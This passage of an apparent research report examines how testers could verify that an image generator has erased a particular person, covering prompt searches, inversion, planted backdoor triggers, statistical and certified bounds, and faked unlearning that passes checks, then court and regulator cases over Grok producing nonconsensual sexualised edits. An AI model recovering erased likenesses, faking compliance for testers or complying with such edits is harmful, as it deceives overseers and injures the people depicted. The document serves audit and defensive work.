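The choice of features matters too. In a separate comparison after UCE had erased cats, features chosen by the researchers' own rule brought the cat back in 8 of 48 pictures, while features chosen by an older rule brought it back in 21. For painters' styles, adding the whole average difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt, without the autoencoder, worked better. It restored the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner, which the selected features had mostly failed to do.

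Features for a particular person may be harder to find than features for cats. An autoencoder with a few thousand features can't have a separate one for every person a model can draw, so it may represent P's face as a mixture of features that thousands of other faces share. The features that weaken after P's erasure might then be too general to bring P back, even if the face is still in the weights.

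The audit also starts from the original model's response to a name. If the model learned P's face only from unnamed photos, P's name produces no useful response, and the tester has nothing to add to the edited model. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh) describes how steering activations directly can reach concepts that prompts may not, including ones that the training captions describe poorly. For an unnamed person, the tester would have to find the steering direction from photos and would again need control people.

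Before relying on a negative result, the tester should check that the inspection can detect P in a model known to be able to depict P. The tester can add P's features to the original model with a prompt for "a person" and see whether P appears. If not, the same features can't be expected to reveal anything in the edited model. The tester can also inspect a copy in which somebody planted a hidden trigger for P before the erasure. If the trigger still produces P's face but the inspection finds no trace of P, the inspection could also miss P in the released model.

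## How much assurance the tests can give

If a tester generates 3,000 pictures from prompts with P's name and finds no likeness, the model may still depict P occasionally, but the result puts an upper bound on how often.

### The rule of three

If each picture independently has a chance p of being a likeness, the chance that all n pictures are clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

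$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of n test pictures depicts the person, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the rate of likenesses. With 3,000 clean pictures, the bound is 0.1%, so a service that makes a million pictures a day from the same kinds of prompts could still produce up to 1,000 likenesses a day. Lowering the bound to one a day would take 3 million clean pictures, or 69 days on one graphics card at two seconds per picture.

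The bound also has to allow for likenesses that the face matcher misses. If the matcher catches only 80% of all likenesses, the tester detects them at a rate of 0.8p, so the bound on p rises to 3/(0.8 × 3,000) = 0.125%. The 80% is also an estimate. If it comes from catching 40 of 50 known likenesses, the true figure could be as low as about 69%, which raises the bound to roughly 0.145%.

If the 3,000 pictures come from 30 prompts with 100 seeds each, they bound the average rate only for those 30 prompts. Up to about 10% of other prompts of the same kind might still readily produce pictures of P. Using 3,000 different prompts once each takes no more pictures and gives the bound the tester wanted.

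If the true rate is 0.1%, about one run in 20 comes out clean by luck. A developer who commissioned 20 runs would have a 64% chance of getting at least one clean run to publish. The tester should therefore register every run in advance and report them all.

### Requests that nobody sampled

The bound applies only to requests chosen the way the tester chose them. Suppose one sentence in 10 million makes the model draw P every time. A sample of 3,000 sentences would almost certainly miss it. But once somebody finds it and posts it online, anyone who copies it can make the model draw P.

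Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026), in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, measured how much the result of a test depends on the number of queries. They attacked versions of SD-Turbo, a fast relative of Stable Diffusion, from which three methods had removed sexual content. With 100 queries, the attacks' average success rate was 0% for all three methods. With 10,000 queries, it was 8% for ESD, 60% for TraSCE and 65% for UCE, and all three rates were still rising.

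The rule of three doesn't apply to a search like this, because each try depends on the results of earlier ones. If the search fails, the tester can report only that this search found nothing in this many queries.

### A certificate for nearby prompts

Mansi and colleagues also tried to bound the chance of a likeness for a whole region of embeddings around a concept. They settled for a statistical bound because an exact one would require a perfect judge and checking every possible starting noise across a continuous range of embeddings, which isn't feasible.

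Their program takes the embedding of a prompt about P and shifts it in a direction associated with P. One classifier checks whether the shifted embedding still refers to P, and another checks whether the resulting picture shows P. The certified bound is

$$B = \hat p_{\text{text}} + \hat p_{\text{image}} + \hat e_{\text{text}} + \hat e_{\text{image}} + m$$

Here p̂_text is the share of shifted embeddings that no longer refer to P, which count as possible failures, and p̂_image is the share of pictures that show P. The two ê terms are the classifiers' measured error rates, and m allows for sampling error. By the theorem, the true rate is at most B with 99% confidence.

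In a worked example for violence on an unedited model, SDXL-Turbo, the bound was 26.8 + 15.8 + 13.4 + 13.7 + 4.0 = 73.7%, although the classifier found violence in only 15.8% of the pictures.

They then tested ten celebrities. The table gives averages for SD-Turbo.

| Erasure method | Best of three prompt attacks | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 3.4% | 5.3% |
| CoGFD | 8.6% | 9.5% |
| MACE | 15.0% | 53.6% |
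| ESD | 40.0% | 55.2% |

Mansi and colleagues interpret the large gaps as leakage that the attacks missed. That may be right, but poor classifiers also raise the bound, so a high bound doesn't show that the model often draws the person.

With the sample sizes in these tests, the bound can't fall below 4%, even for a model that never draws P. Cutting the sampling margin to a tenth would take a hundred times as many samples, or more than a million pictures for each of the two image measurements.

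Of these results, the theorem comes closest to what P needs because it applies to image models and real people. However, it bounds an average over a chosen distribution of embeddings, so even with a bound of 5%, P could always appear in some small region. It also assumes independent samples, whereas the experiments produced about 138,000 embeddings by shifting 600 prompts. In 4 of 36 comparisons, none involving celebrities, an attack succeeded more often than the certified bound allowed. The researchers suggest that the odd wording of those attack prompts put them outside the directions the program explored. The certificate doesn't cover uploaded photos, deliberately chosen starting noise or changes to the weights.

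### Methods that promise provable erasure

Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, claim provable erasure for a method called SCORE, which they tested on celebrity faces among other things. It trains the model until a classifier can't tell from a picture whether the prompt contained the erased concept. Written for P, the aim is

$$P(X \mid C=1) = P(X \mid C=0)$$

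where X is the picture and C = 1 means that the prompt contains P. A model that drew P in every picture, whatever the prompt, would also satisfy this condition.

The proof that SCORE resists attacks assumes that pictures from attack prompts follow the same distribution as those from ordinary prompts, but an attack works by finding prompts for which this is false. The paper also bounds the remaining information by log(1/(1 − 2e)), where e is the error rate of the best possible classifier. This bound is backwards, because it is zero when the classifier is always right and the picture reveals the most, and infinite when the classifier can only guess. SCORE may still work well in practice, but these proofs don't guarantee it.

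*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) guarantees perfect erasure from representations, the lists of numbers that a model computes, assuming they can take only a finite set of values with a known distribution. The guarantee doesn't cover the pictures an image generator can produce.

Certified unlearning gives a stronger guarantee about the weights. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, limit the size of the weights or of the training steps, add random noise, and train the network on the data it is allowed to keep. Their guarantee compares the result with a reference model that goes through the same process but never saw the deleted data. For any test T that a tester could run on the weights,

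$$\Pr[T(\text{treated}) = 1] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[T(\text{reference}) = 1] + \delta$$

With the values used, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, a test that produces P's face from the reference model 1% of the time can produce it from the treated model at most about 2.7% of the time. This limit also applies to inversion and fine-tuning. But if inversion with P's photos already works on the reference model 40% of the time, the limit exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

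The guarantee covers only the training samples the developer lists, so it would not cover a photo of P that the developer missed. The method also needs the retained data. Koloskova and colleagues tested it on image classifiers with about 4,000 and 20,000 weights, and on small networks added to a larger one that they left unchanged. They acknowledge that the method becomes harder to use as the number of weights grows. Image generators have hundreds of millions of weights or more.

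In *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues (2025) developed a method with theoretical guarantees for making diffusion models unlearn particular training images, and tested it on celebrity portraits. On Stable Diffusion, it reduced the reproduction of memorised images for nearly 90% of the prompts they tried. Here too, the guarantee covers only the photos that the developer lists.

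Another survey entitled *SoK* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bounds how much a model can recover when its weights change. Its theorem covers weights scattered randomly around a centre within a fixed distance of the tested model. Suppose that distance equals the spread of the scatter, and 98.9% of randomly altered copies of the tested model draw P in at most 3% of pictures. Models with weights scattered around any such centre then have at least a 90% chance of drawing P in no more than 3% of pictures. The mathematics could apply to P's likeness, but the experiments used image classifiers and text models. A user who fine-tunes the model can also move the weights beyond the distance the theorem covers.

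### Why removal is hard to prove

A developer might offer its training log as proof that it never used P's photos. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that neither the final weights nor the log can prove this. Each training step averages the changes computed from a small batch of examples. If a batch with P's photo gives changes of 2 and 4, and another batch gives 1 and 5, both average 3. A dishonest developer could therefore replace the first batch with the second in the log, and the recorded weights would still match. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can prove only that it ran a particular algorithm, and only if that algorithm allows outside checks.

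The argument depends on the verifier tolerating small errors when repeating the training steps. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, found that existing forgeries produce errors that are often several orders of magnitude larger than ordinary differences between computers, so a careful verifier could detect these forgeries. The researchers didn't rule out better forgeries, although they suspect that exact ones may be computationally infeasible to find.

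*zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes cryptographic proofs that a developer carried out an unlearning procedure, without revealing the underlying data, and includes defences against forged batches. Such a proof would help P if the procedure were retraining without P's photos, but for UCE it would prove only that the developer had run UCE.

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, prove a different limit, which applies to unlearning methods that use only the data to be forgotten. In their simplified linear setting, when such a method is applied to two models trained on the same data in a different order, the models' predictions move apart exponentially as unlearning continues. At most one of them can therefore match a model retrained without the forgotten data. They observed a similar divergence in language models with 1 to 14 billion weights.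 This is another reason to test each edited model separately, but it doesn't show that removing P from an image model is impossible. The result also doesn't cover methods that use retained data, prepare for deletion during training or rely on certified procedures.

A hidden trigger could also escape every test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a classifier can have a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even one with access to the weights.

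### Passing a test without forgetting

*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, considers a dishonest developer who can alter training data and logs or tune the final model to pass the checks. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, built two such deceptions for image classifiers, including one that recognises faces. They faked the removal of a whole class, such as one person, by retraining only the last layer. They faked the removal of particular pictures without changing the weights, by intercepting queries about those pictures and returning answers typical of pictures outside the training data.

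Tests based on outputs accepted these fakes about 97% of the time. The researchers then compared the original and altered models' internal activity, using retained examples as controls, and rejected more than 99% of the fakes. This comparison shows whether the developer changed how the network processes the target, but such a change doesn't prove that no information about the target remains.

An image service could use the same trick by recognising a tester's account or prompts and applying a stricter filter to those requests. The tester should therefore use ordinary accounts and keep the prompts secret until the test is over.

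### Statements a tester could sign

None of these results would justify signing a statement that the model cannot depict P. A tester could sign narrower statements, each giving the number of attempts and the date.

| Statement | Tests needed | Access | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model does not respond to P's name | Varied prompts with P's name and with made-up names | Public interface | P's name produces P more often than the made-up names do |
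| Descriptions without the name do not produce P | Offices, roles and events taken from captions of P's photos | Public interface | A description that doesn't list P's features produces P more often than chance |
| A prompt search of a stated size did not find P | Several automatic searches, at least one unknown to the developer | Usually the weights | A prompt produces P with new seeds, while the same search fails for unseen people |
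| Inversion recovers P no better than unseen people | Textual and latent inversion with matched controls | Weights | P is clearly easier to recover than the controls |
| Training on other people does not bring P back | Fine-tuning on several sets of pictures without P | Weights | P's name produces P after the training |
| The model relearns P no faster than an unseen person | Relearning speed with matched controls | Weights | P needs clearly fewer steps than the controls |
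| The service does not return P from uploaded photos | Uploads of new photos of P with varied requests | Public interface with uploads | The service returns a new picture of P |

Each statement needs its own tests, because a model can pass a demanding test and fail an easier one. UCE, for example, largely passed the test of training the model on images of other people, but planted triggers still made the model produce images of the erased celebrities.

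A developer who claims removal also has to show that the model relearns P no more slowly than it learns strangers.

### A full protocol for P

Suppose a developer has erased P from a model that it offers through an app, and wants a tester to sign all seven statements. The developer pays for the testing, but P can reject any tester with business ties to the developer. Before generating any pictures, the tester deposits a dated plan with a third party. The numbers below are examples.

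1. The developer hands over the original and edited weights, together with the exact versions of the text encoder, filters and other software. The tester records a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. The tester chooses a face matcher that the developer didn't use and sets it to 1 false match in 1,000 for people of P's sex, age and origin. People who know P check every match without seeing the prompts. On known likenesses, this procedure must catch at least 80%.
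3. The tester recruits 20 volunteers who are absent from the training data and resemble P in sex, age and origin. The tester also prepares 20 made-up names and a copy of the original model with a planted trigger for P, which the developer erases in the same way as the released model.
4. The tester runs 3,000 different prompts with P's name, 3,000 with made-up names and 3,000 descriptions. Three automatic searches get 200 hours of computing time each, and two experienced people get a week to try whatever they like.
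5. With the weights, the tester runs both kinds of inversion, trains copies on three sets of pictures of other people, measures relearning speed and inspects the network's features. Every test that uses photos of P also runs on the volunteers. In the app, the tester uploads new photos of P with 500 different requests.
6. The tester runs the same tests on the original model to check that they can find P there, and measures the damage to other faces.

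The plan also has to say what counts as failure. If seven independent tests each have a 5% chance of wrongly failing a model, the chance of at least one false failure is about 30%. The comparisons with 20 volunteers can also wrongly fail a model, since P would rank first by chance once in 21 tests. If P ranks first, the tester can repeat the test with 20 new volunteers, because the chance of P ranking first both times by luck is 1 in 441.

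Suppose none of the text prompts or searches produces P. P ranks ninth of 21 in textual inversion and eleventh in latent inversion, and training on other people doesn't bring P back. The model relearns P in 380 steps, compared with 250 to 600 for the volunteers and 40 for P in the original model. But 90 of the 500 upload requests return P in a new scene.

The tester can then sign the six statements about text and weights but must refuse to sign the one about uploads. The statement about the name should include the bound of 0.125%. In the statement about relearning, the tester should add that the test would probably have missed a small advantage for P, because the volunteers varied so much. If the tester had run out of time before completing latent inversion, they would also have to leave the statement about inversion unsigned.

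### Damage to other faces

A model can pass many of these tests simply because it has become bad at drawing people. *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization* (2026) makes the same point about deleted pictures.

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, measured such damage with a benchmark of over 100 concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4. After erasing "cat", for example, they asked the model for tigers and cheetahs. These are their average recognition rates:

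| Model | Erased objects | Similar objects it should keep | Similar artists it should keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 86.5% | 85.0% | 69.0% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | 61.0% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% | 40.3% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 49.2% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% | 27.4% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 22.8% |

UCE did the least damage but was also the least thorough at erasing the target objects. Amara and colleagues concluded that the edited models weren't ready for deployment. Their main comparison didn't cover real people's faces, but it suggests that tests after erasing P should include P's relatives, lookalikes and people who share P's name. A general list of celebrities could miss the damage if it falls mainly on those people.

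The tester should report this damage separately. Fuchi and Takagi multiply four scores for erasure and preservation, then take the fourth root of the product. A model with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 still gets 0.62 overall, which hides a serious failure. The plan for P's protocol might instead require that the recognition rate for 100 other people fall by no more than five percentage points, and that no single person's rate fall by more than 20 points.

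### One checkpoint, one set of filters, one date

A certificate covers the checkpoint (saved set of weights) the tester examined and the filters in use on the test date. Even if the developer changes nothing, somebody may publish a stronger attack the next day, so a certificate should expire, perhaps after six months, or earlier if a new attack succeeds on similar models.

*Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (2024) argues that a trusted third party should be able to verify unlearning even after later fine-tuning or pruning, which removes some of a network's weights. Which of P's tests need repeating depends on the update. A new upload filter requires repeating the upload tests, while new weights or a new text encoder require repeating the whole protocol. Erasing other people from the model also counts as an update. *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization*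 compares pictures generated immediately after a deletion with those generated after all later deletions, and P's tester should do the same.

Two apps can use the same weights and still give different results. One may accept uploads while the other takes only text, or one may use a language model to rewrite the user's prompt and replace P's name with a description. Results from testing the weights apply to both apps if both load the same file without add-ons, but the tester has to repeat the interface tests in each app.

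Confirming that the tested model is the deployed one is easy when the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can compare the hash of the download with the one on the certificate. It is much harder for a hosted service. Zhou and colleagues explicitly leave this problem out and assume that the verifier has the right model.

If the service lets users set the seed, the tester can send the same prompts, seeds and settings to the service and to the certified copy. If both use the same weights, the pictures should match except for small numerical differences between computers. If the service secretly sends 1% of requests to another model, 300 comparisons have a 95% chance of including at least one of those requests, provided the service can't recognise the tester. Where users can't set the seed, secure hardware that signs a record of the loaded weights could provide better evidence. Otherwise,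 P has to rely on the developer's word and on repeated tests from ordinary accounts, which can reveal a failure but can't show which weights the service uses.

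## Who has to prove that the safeguards work: court and regulator cases

Few court or regulator cases concern a model that is supposed to be unable to depict a particular person. Most concern sexualised images of real people that users made by uploading photos to Grok, xAI's chatbot. The photos supplied the faces, so erasing these people from Grok's weights wouldn't have protected them. The cases are still relevant because xAI repeatedly stated that its safeguards worked, and judges, regulators and journalists had to decide whether to believe it.

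Grok's image editor became available to users of the social network X at the end of December 2025. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated from a sample that Grok then produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. Lawsuits followed, and Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a federal judge in California let a proposed class action by women go ahead.

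Some people have sued only over images of themselves. InternetUA's *Суд у США призупинив закон проти ШІ-«роздягання»* (2026) mentions a New York suit by Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's sons, over dozens of degrading deepfakes. Jess Asato, a British MP, has the claim closest to P's position: she wants a court to make xAI prevent Grok from creating manipulated images of her.

### The Amsterdam judgment

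The Amsterdam District Court examined the safeguards in detail in its judgment of 26 March 2026 (Rechtbank Amsterdam, *Vonnis in kort geding*, 2026). Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that combats online sexual abuse, had sued xAI and two companies that operate X. It used summary proceedings, in which a judge rules quickly on what is plausible and examines the evidence less fully than in an ordinary trial.

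All the parties said they wanted to stop Grok from undressing real people without their consent and from producing sexual images of children. They disagreed about whether the companies were doing enough.

Offlimits demanded changes on 4 February. The companies replied on 6 March, after Offlimits served its summons. Their lawyers wrote that they "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok's current image functions permitted intimate images of real, identifiable people without consent. In the same letter, they described safeguards that "restrict" users' ability to generate images of real people in revealing clothes. The lawyers' denial allowed for no exceptions, although a restriction can stop most requests and still let some through.

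The two sides met on 9 March. Offlimits said that its tests had still produced such images, and the companies' lawyers wrote the same day to ask for the account and tool used, the exact prompts, the dates and the results. The requests were sensible, because nobody can properly check a reported failure without these details. After the meeting, Offlimits tested Grok again and got it to turn a photo of a real person into a video of that person in a sexualised scene. It sent the companies examples of Grok's output on 11 March, the day before the hearing.

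The companies told the court that their safeguards made it impossible to generate sexual images of children with Grok, but also that guaranteeing 100% compliance was technically impossible. The judge found these claims inconsistent. The second is more believable, since no test of a large image service can rule out every failure, but a company that relies on it can't also claim that failures never happen.

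The judge also didn't see why the January safeguards applied to Grok inside X and the grok.com chatbot but apparently not to the standalone app. If the app lacked them, even a perfect test of the website would have shown nothing about the app.

The companies tried to rebut the new evidence by repeating Offlimits' prompts, which Grok inside X refused. The judge held that this was not enough to remove the doubts, and added that the companies had not tested prompts that gave a minor's age, because such prompts are prohibited. Their claim of impossibility was therefore untested for those prompts.

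### The order and its penalties

The judge prohibited xAI from using the undressing function to generate sexual images of people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, and from distributing such images. A second prohibition covers sexual images of children in the Netherlands. The companies that run X may not offer Grok there while it breaks the prohibitions that apply to them.

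Each of the three companies faces a penalty of €100,000 for every day or part of a day on which it breaks its part of the order, up to €10 million, which it would reach after 100 days of violations. *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (Golunova, 2026) mentions a single cap of €10 million, but the judgment sets one for each company, so the total could reach €30 million. There is no public sign so far of an appeal or a penalty, though either could have happened without making the news.

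The judge reasoned that if the companies really had made such images impossible, as they said, they would never have to pay anything. This is a good answer to a flat denial, but it is less fair to a company with a very good but imperfect safeguard, because the order sets no tolerated failure rate. Suppose users attempt a forbidden edit a million times a day and one attempt in 10 million succeeds. Grok would then produce a forbidden image about every ten days, and the company would reach the penalty cap after roughly 1,000 days if somebody discovered and proved every failure.

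The judgment also protects people according to where they live, which an image service normally doesn't know. Offlimits (2026) concludes that xAI may no longer offer the undressing function anywhere in the world, because Grok doesn't check where the people in the photos live. This conclusion isn't in the judgment, but the practical argument for it is strong. Blocking Dutch users would not stop somebody in Texas from undressing a resident of Amsterdam. To protect only Dutch residents, xAI would have to identify every person in every uploaded photo, whereas it could block all such edits without identifying anyone.

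### Who carried the burden

xAI argued at the hearing that it couldn't stop all abuse and shouldn't pay for what malicious users do, according to a news report reposted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. In the same report, Offlimits' director, Robbert Hoving, says of the ruling that "the burden is on the company". The report also describes a demonstration in the courtroom on 9 March, but the hearing took place on 12 March, and the judgment refers to screenshots.

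Hoving's summary is a little too simple, because Offlimits first had to make it plausible that there were good reasons to doubt the safeguards. The video did that, and Offlimits did not have to show how often Grok failed. The companies then had to show concretely that their measures worked. They had described the measures and repeated some prompts, but the judge found neither sufficient.

The companies also argued that users generate the images and merely use Grok as a tool. The judge replied that xAI controls what Grok can do, so it is the right party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it is liable for them. A developer may therefore have a good defence against paying damages for what a user did and still have to obey an order to change its product.

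Once somebody has produced credible evidence of a failure, there is a practical reason to put the burden on the developer. xAI could search its logs for the request that led to the video, find out which filter let it through, and count how many similar requests had succeeded that month. Offlimits could only prompt Grok and save the output. But a developer can't investigate a complaint that gives no prompt, date or account, so a fair rule would require the complainant to supply these details and the developer to supply the rest of the evidence.

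The judgment is a provisional ruling about one service on the evidence of March 2026, so it doesn't establish that every developer must prove its safeguards. Its reasoning also depended heavily on how absolute the companies' statements were. If they had said that Grok refused 99.9% of such requests and explained how they had measured this, a single video would have weakened their case much less.

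### What a single counterexample shows

One video was enough to contradict the claim that Grok's image functions did not permit such images, because a single counterexample disproves a claim of impossibility. The video couldn't show how often Grok failed.

Repeating the prompts was a weak reply for reasons beyond those in the judgment. Image generation involves chance, so a prompt that succeeded once may fail the next time. If Grok refused a certain request nine times out of ten, it would still refuse ten repetitions in a row 35% of the time. Even after ten refusals, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 26%. A company can also change its filters overnight, so a refusal on 11 or 12 March wouldn't show what Grok did on 9 March. And the companies reported the refusals for Grok inside X, which is only one of several ways to reach the image generator.

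The companies could have given a better reply by running the same request many times, through every interface, on the software as it stood on 9 March. If Grok had refused all 3,000 times, for example, they could have argued that the video was a rare accident or that Offlimits' account of it was wrong. They would still have had to withdraw their categorical denial unless they could show that Grok had not made the video.

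A single picture would not always be enough for P. In the Amsterdam case, nobody disputed whose face appeared in the video, because Offlimits had uploaded that person's photo. If P obtains a picture from a text prompt, the developer can object that the face resembles P by chance, and P would need a comparison with made-up names to answer that. The video also refutes only a claim about what the service delivers, because the face came from the photo.

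### An order to protect one named person

After Asato publicly criticised Musk and Grok, users prompted Grok to make sexualised images of her. ABC News' *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company* (2026) reports that she announced her claim in June 2026. The claim is for misuse of private information and breach of British data protection law, and she seeks damages and a formal acknowledgement that xAI acted unlawfully.

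According to The Next Web's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026), the MP, Asato, has also asked the High Court in London to order "effective and permanent technical measures" that prevent Grok from creating manipulated images of her. Her solicitor, Ravi Naik, argues that xAI's design decisions should have legal consequences. Asato says xAI's internal instructions required the model to refuse help with crimes but placed "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content".

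The Amsterdam video showed that a safeguard had failed, whereas the instruction, if the court accepts Asato's account of it, would show that xAI had decided not to have a certain safeguard. An internal document can establish such a decision more clearly than any number of prompts typed into Grok.

xAI, now called SpaceXSI, filed its defence on 29 October. Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026), a Reuters report of 20 November, sets out the main points. The company says that it has removed the images of Asato that broke its terms. It argues that reasonable viewers would recognise the remaining ones as AI-generated, fictitious and implausible, so that she has no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. It also denies breaching data protection law, partly because it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts", and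 says she is not entitled to the order.

SpaceXSI's argument about implausible images depends on whether viewers would believe that the scene really happened. Researchers test whether a picture shows a particular person, which a face matcher or a friend of Asato's can decide in her case. An obviously fabricated picture can still be a perfect likeness, so even a flawless measurement of likeness wouldn't settle that part of the case.

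Asato replies that the company's position is inconsistent. According to Claims Journal, she says it admits making users' requests more graphic, using pictures it found online and posting the results under its own account. If so, this affects testing as well as liability. A tester who saves only what the user typed would miss the request that the image model received. Typing Asato's name without uploading a photo might also produce her face from one that Grok found online, so the result would not show that the model's weights contained her likeness.

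The case is at an early stage. The court has not ruled on the defence or the order, and in July the case had no hearing date.

### What evidence could show compliance

If Asato wins, the court will have to define "effective" in a way that somebody can check. SpaceXSI would need a block in the service itself, because Grok could still work from a photo of her even if she were removed from the weights. The right test depends on what kind of block the company chooses.

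Testing whether Grok can produce sexualised images of Asato may create the very images she went to court to prevent. The Next Web reports that Britain has also moved to make creating such images without consent a crime. Consenting adult volunteers can take her place in much of the testing.

| Possible block | How to test it without sexualised images of Asato | What the test could miss |
|---|---|---|
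| No sexualised edits of any real person | Volunteers request such edits of their own photos | Kinds of request that nobody tried |
| No edits of Asato at all | Testers upload new photos of her and ask for harmless changes | Photos in which the system fails to recognise her |
| No sexualised edits of Asato only | The company adds volunteers to the same block, and testers request such edits of them | Faces that the system recognises less reliably than others |

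The general block is the easiest to test, and it doesn't require Asato to hand over a face template. But it might not satisfy her order as reported, which covers manipulated images, not only sexual ones. A picture that puts her behind a different desk and a political cartoon made from her photo are both manipulated images. The court would have to say which kinds Grok must refuse before anyone could count failures.

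Suppose 20 volunteers each make 150 requests and Grok refuses all 3,000. By the rule of three, the average failure rate for such requests and volunteers is at most about 0.1%, if the requests are independent. They aren't fully independent, because the block may fail repeatedly for a face that the system recognises badly. If the block fails for one person in 20, a group of 20 volunteers has a 36% chance of including nobody for whom it fails (0.95^20). A tester who wants to protect Asato in particular should therefore also check that the system recognises her in many different photos, either by requesting harmless edits or by switching off the picture generator.

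The tests would have to cover the website, the app and every way of reaching Grok through X, for both still pictures and video. They should include requests that contain only Asato's name. The company should record each request as it reads after any rewriting, and people who know Asato should judge doubtful pictures.

To make sure the measures are permanent, the court could require a new test after each update and at regular intervals, with the results sent to Asato's lawyers. It could also rely on a daily penalty, as the Amsterdam court did, and let the company decide how to comply.

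The Amsterdam order requires the companies to confirm in writing that they have complied and how, but it doesn't require an independent test. The companies had explained their measures before the judgment, and the judge found the explanation insufficient. If their next letter only lists more filters, Offlimits will again have to look for failures itself. A London order for Asato could avoid this weakness by naming a tester, defining what counts as a failure, and giving the tester access to the logs.

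### What regulators can demand

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, has formal powers to gather information, so it doesn't have to rely on what Grok shows to an ordinary user. It opened an investigation of X on 12 January 2026 and has since used those powers to gather what it calls an extensive amount of information. The investigation was still open at the latest update to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), on 14 October, and Ofcom promised another update before the end of the year.

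The investigation concerns different questions from those in Amsterdam. Under the Online Safety Act, X must carry out a suitable and sufficient assessment of the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering it, and remove such content swiftly once it knows about it. One forbidden image doesn't prove that X broke these duties, because a service with proportionate measures can still fail occasionally. X could also break the duty to assess risk even if nobody found such an image.

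The burden falls first on Ofcom, which must have reasonable grounds to believe that X has failed before it issues a provisional notice with its evidence. X can then respond before Ofcom makes a final decision. The possible consequences are much larger than in the Amsterdam case. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order payment providers or advertisers to withdraw from the service, or internet providers to block it.

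In October, Ofcom narrowed the investigation to illegal content. It had also been examining whether X protected children from pornography, and had discovered that accounts X had not verified as adult could still access some age-restricted material under specific conditions. X changed its system immediately after Ofcom raised the problem, and Ofcom stopped pursuing that part without making a finding. This is an efficient way to get a fault repaired, but the update doesn't describe how Ofcom checked the change, so outsiders can't tell whether it would withstand a determined test.

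Other authorities can also get beyond the public interface. Prosecutors in Paris, with a cybercrime team and the EU police agency Europol, searched X's offices there on 3 February, according to *Grok sexual deepfake scandal*, a copy of an encyclopedia article. Their inquiry began with suspected manipulation of algorithms and grew to include sexual deepfakes. On 26 January, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X properly assessed and limited the risks before it brought Grok's functions to the EU.

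Governments that block a service face the same problem when they decide whether to let it return. The Philippines lifted its ban on Grok after "corrective actions", according to a headline on the page that MEXC reposted. The phrase indicates that the company acted, but not whether its actions worked. A government could check by repeating the requests that led to the ban, adding new ones that the company hasn't seen, and testing again a few months later. If it accepts a description of new filters instead, it relies on the kind of assurance that the Amsterdam judge refused to accept.

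A company that controls access to an app store can demand changes to an app without proving anything to a judge. The Next Web reports that Apple privately threatened earlier in 2026 to remove Grok from its App Store over non-consensual deepfakes. The people in the pictures have no part in such talks and may never learn what the developer promised.

### Journalists' tests after announced fixes

Journalists supplied much of the early evidence that Grok's safeguards were incomplete. On 14 January, xAI announced measures to stop "the Grok account" from editing real people into revealing clothes. xAI had also said it was limiting image creation and editing to paying subscribers. PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* reports that when the Associated Press checked the day after the announcement, the editing tool was still available to free users through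 a button on X and through the separate Grok website and app.

Part of the gap came from the wording. The new block applied to the Grok account on X, but a reader could easily take it to cover all of Grok. Two months later, the Amsterdam judge noticed that the companies' list of protected interfaces also left out the app. A claim about P needs the same scrutiny, because "Our assistant does not create images of P" may be true of the chat window but not of the photo editor next to it.

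*The Guardian* reported on 16 January that, in its own test, it could still make and post sexualised videos from photos of real, clothed women. Offlimits submitted that article in Amsterdam, and the judgment lists it among the facts. But the companies said they had strengthened the safeguards again by 20 January, so an older test could not show whether Grok was safe in March. Offlimits' video mattered more because it dated from the same day the companies repeated that they couldn't verify Offlimits' complaints.

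Reuters ran a larger test in early February. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded clothed photos of themselves or colleagues and asked for sexually suggestive or degrading edits, according to the financial news site Benzinga. Grok complied with most requests in the first round and with a smaller but still significant share in a second round a few days later. In some requests, the reporters said that the person had not consented or would feel humiliated.

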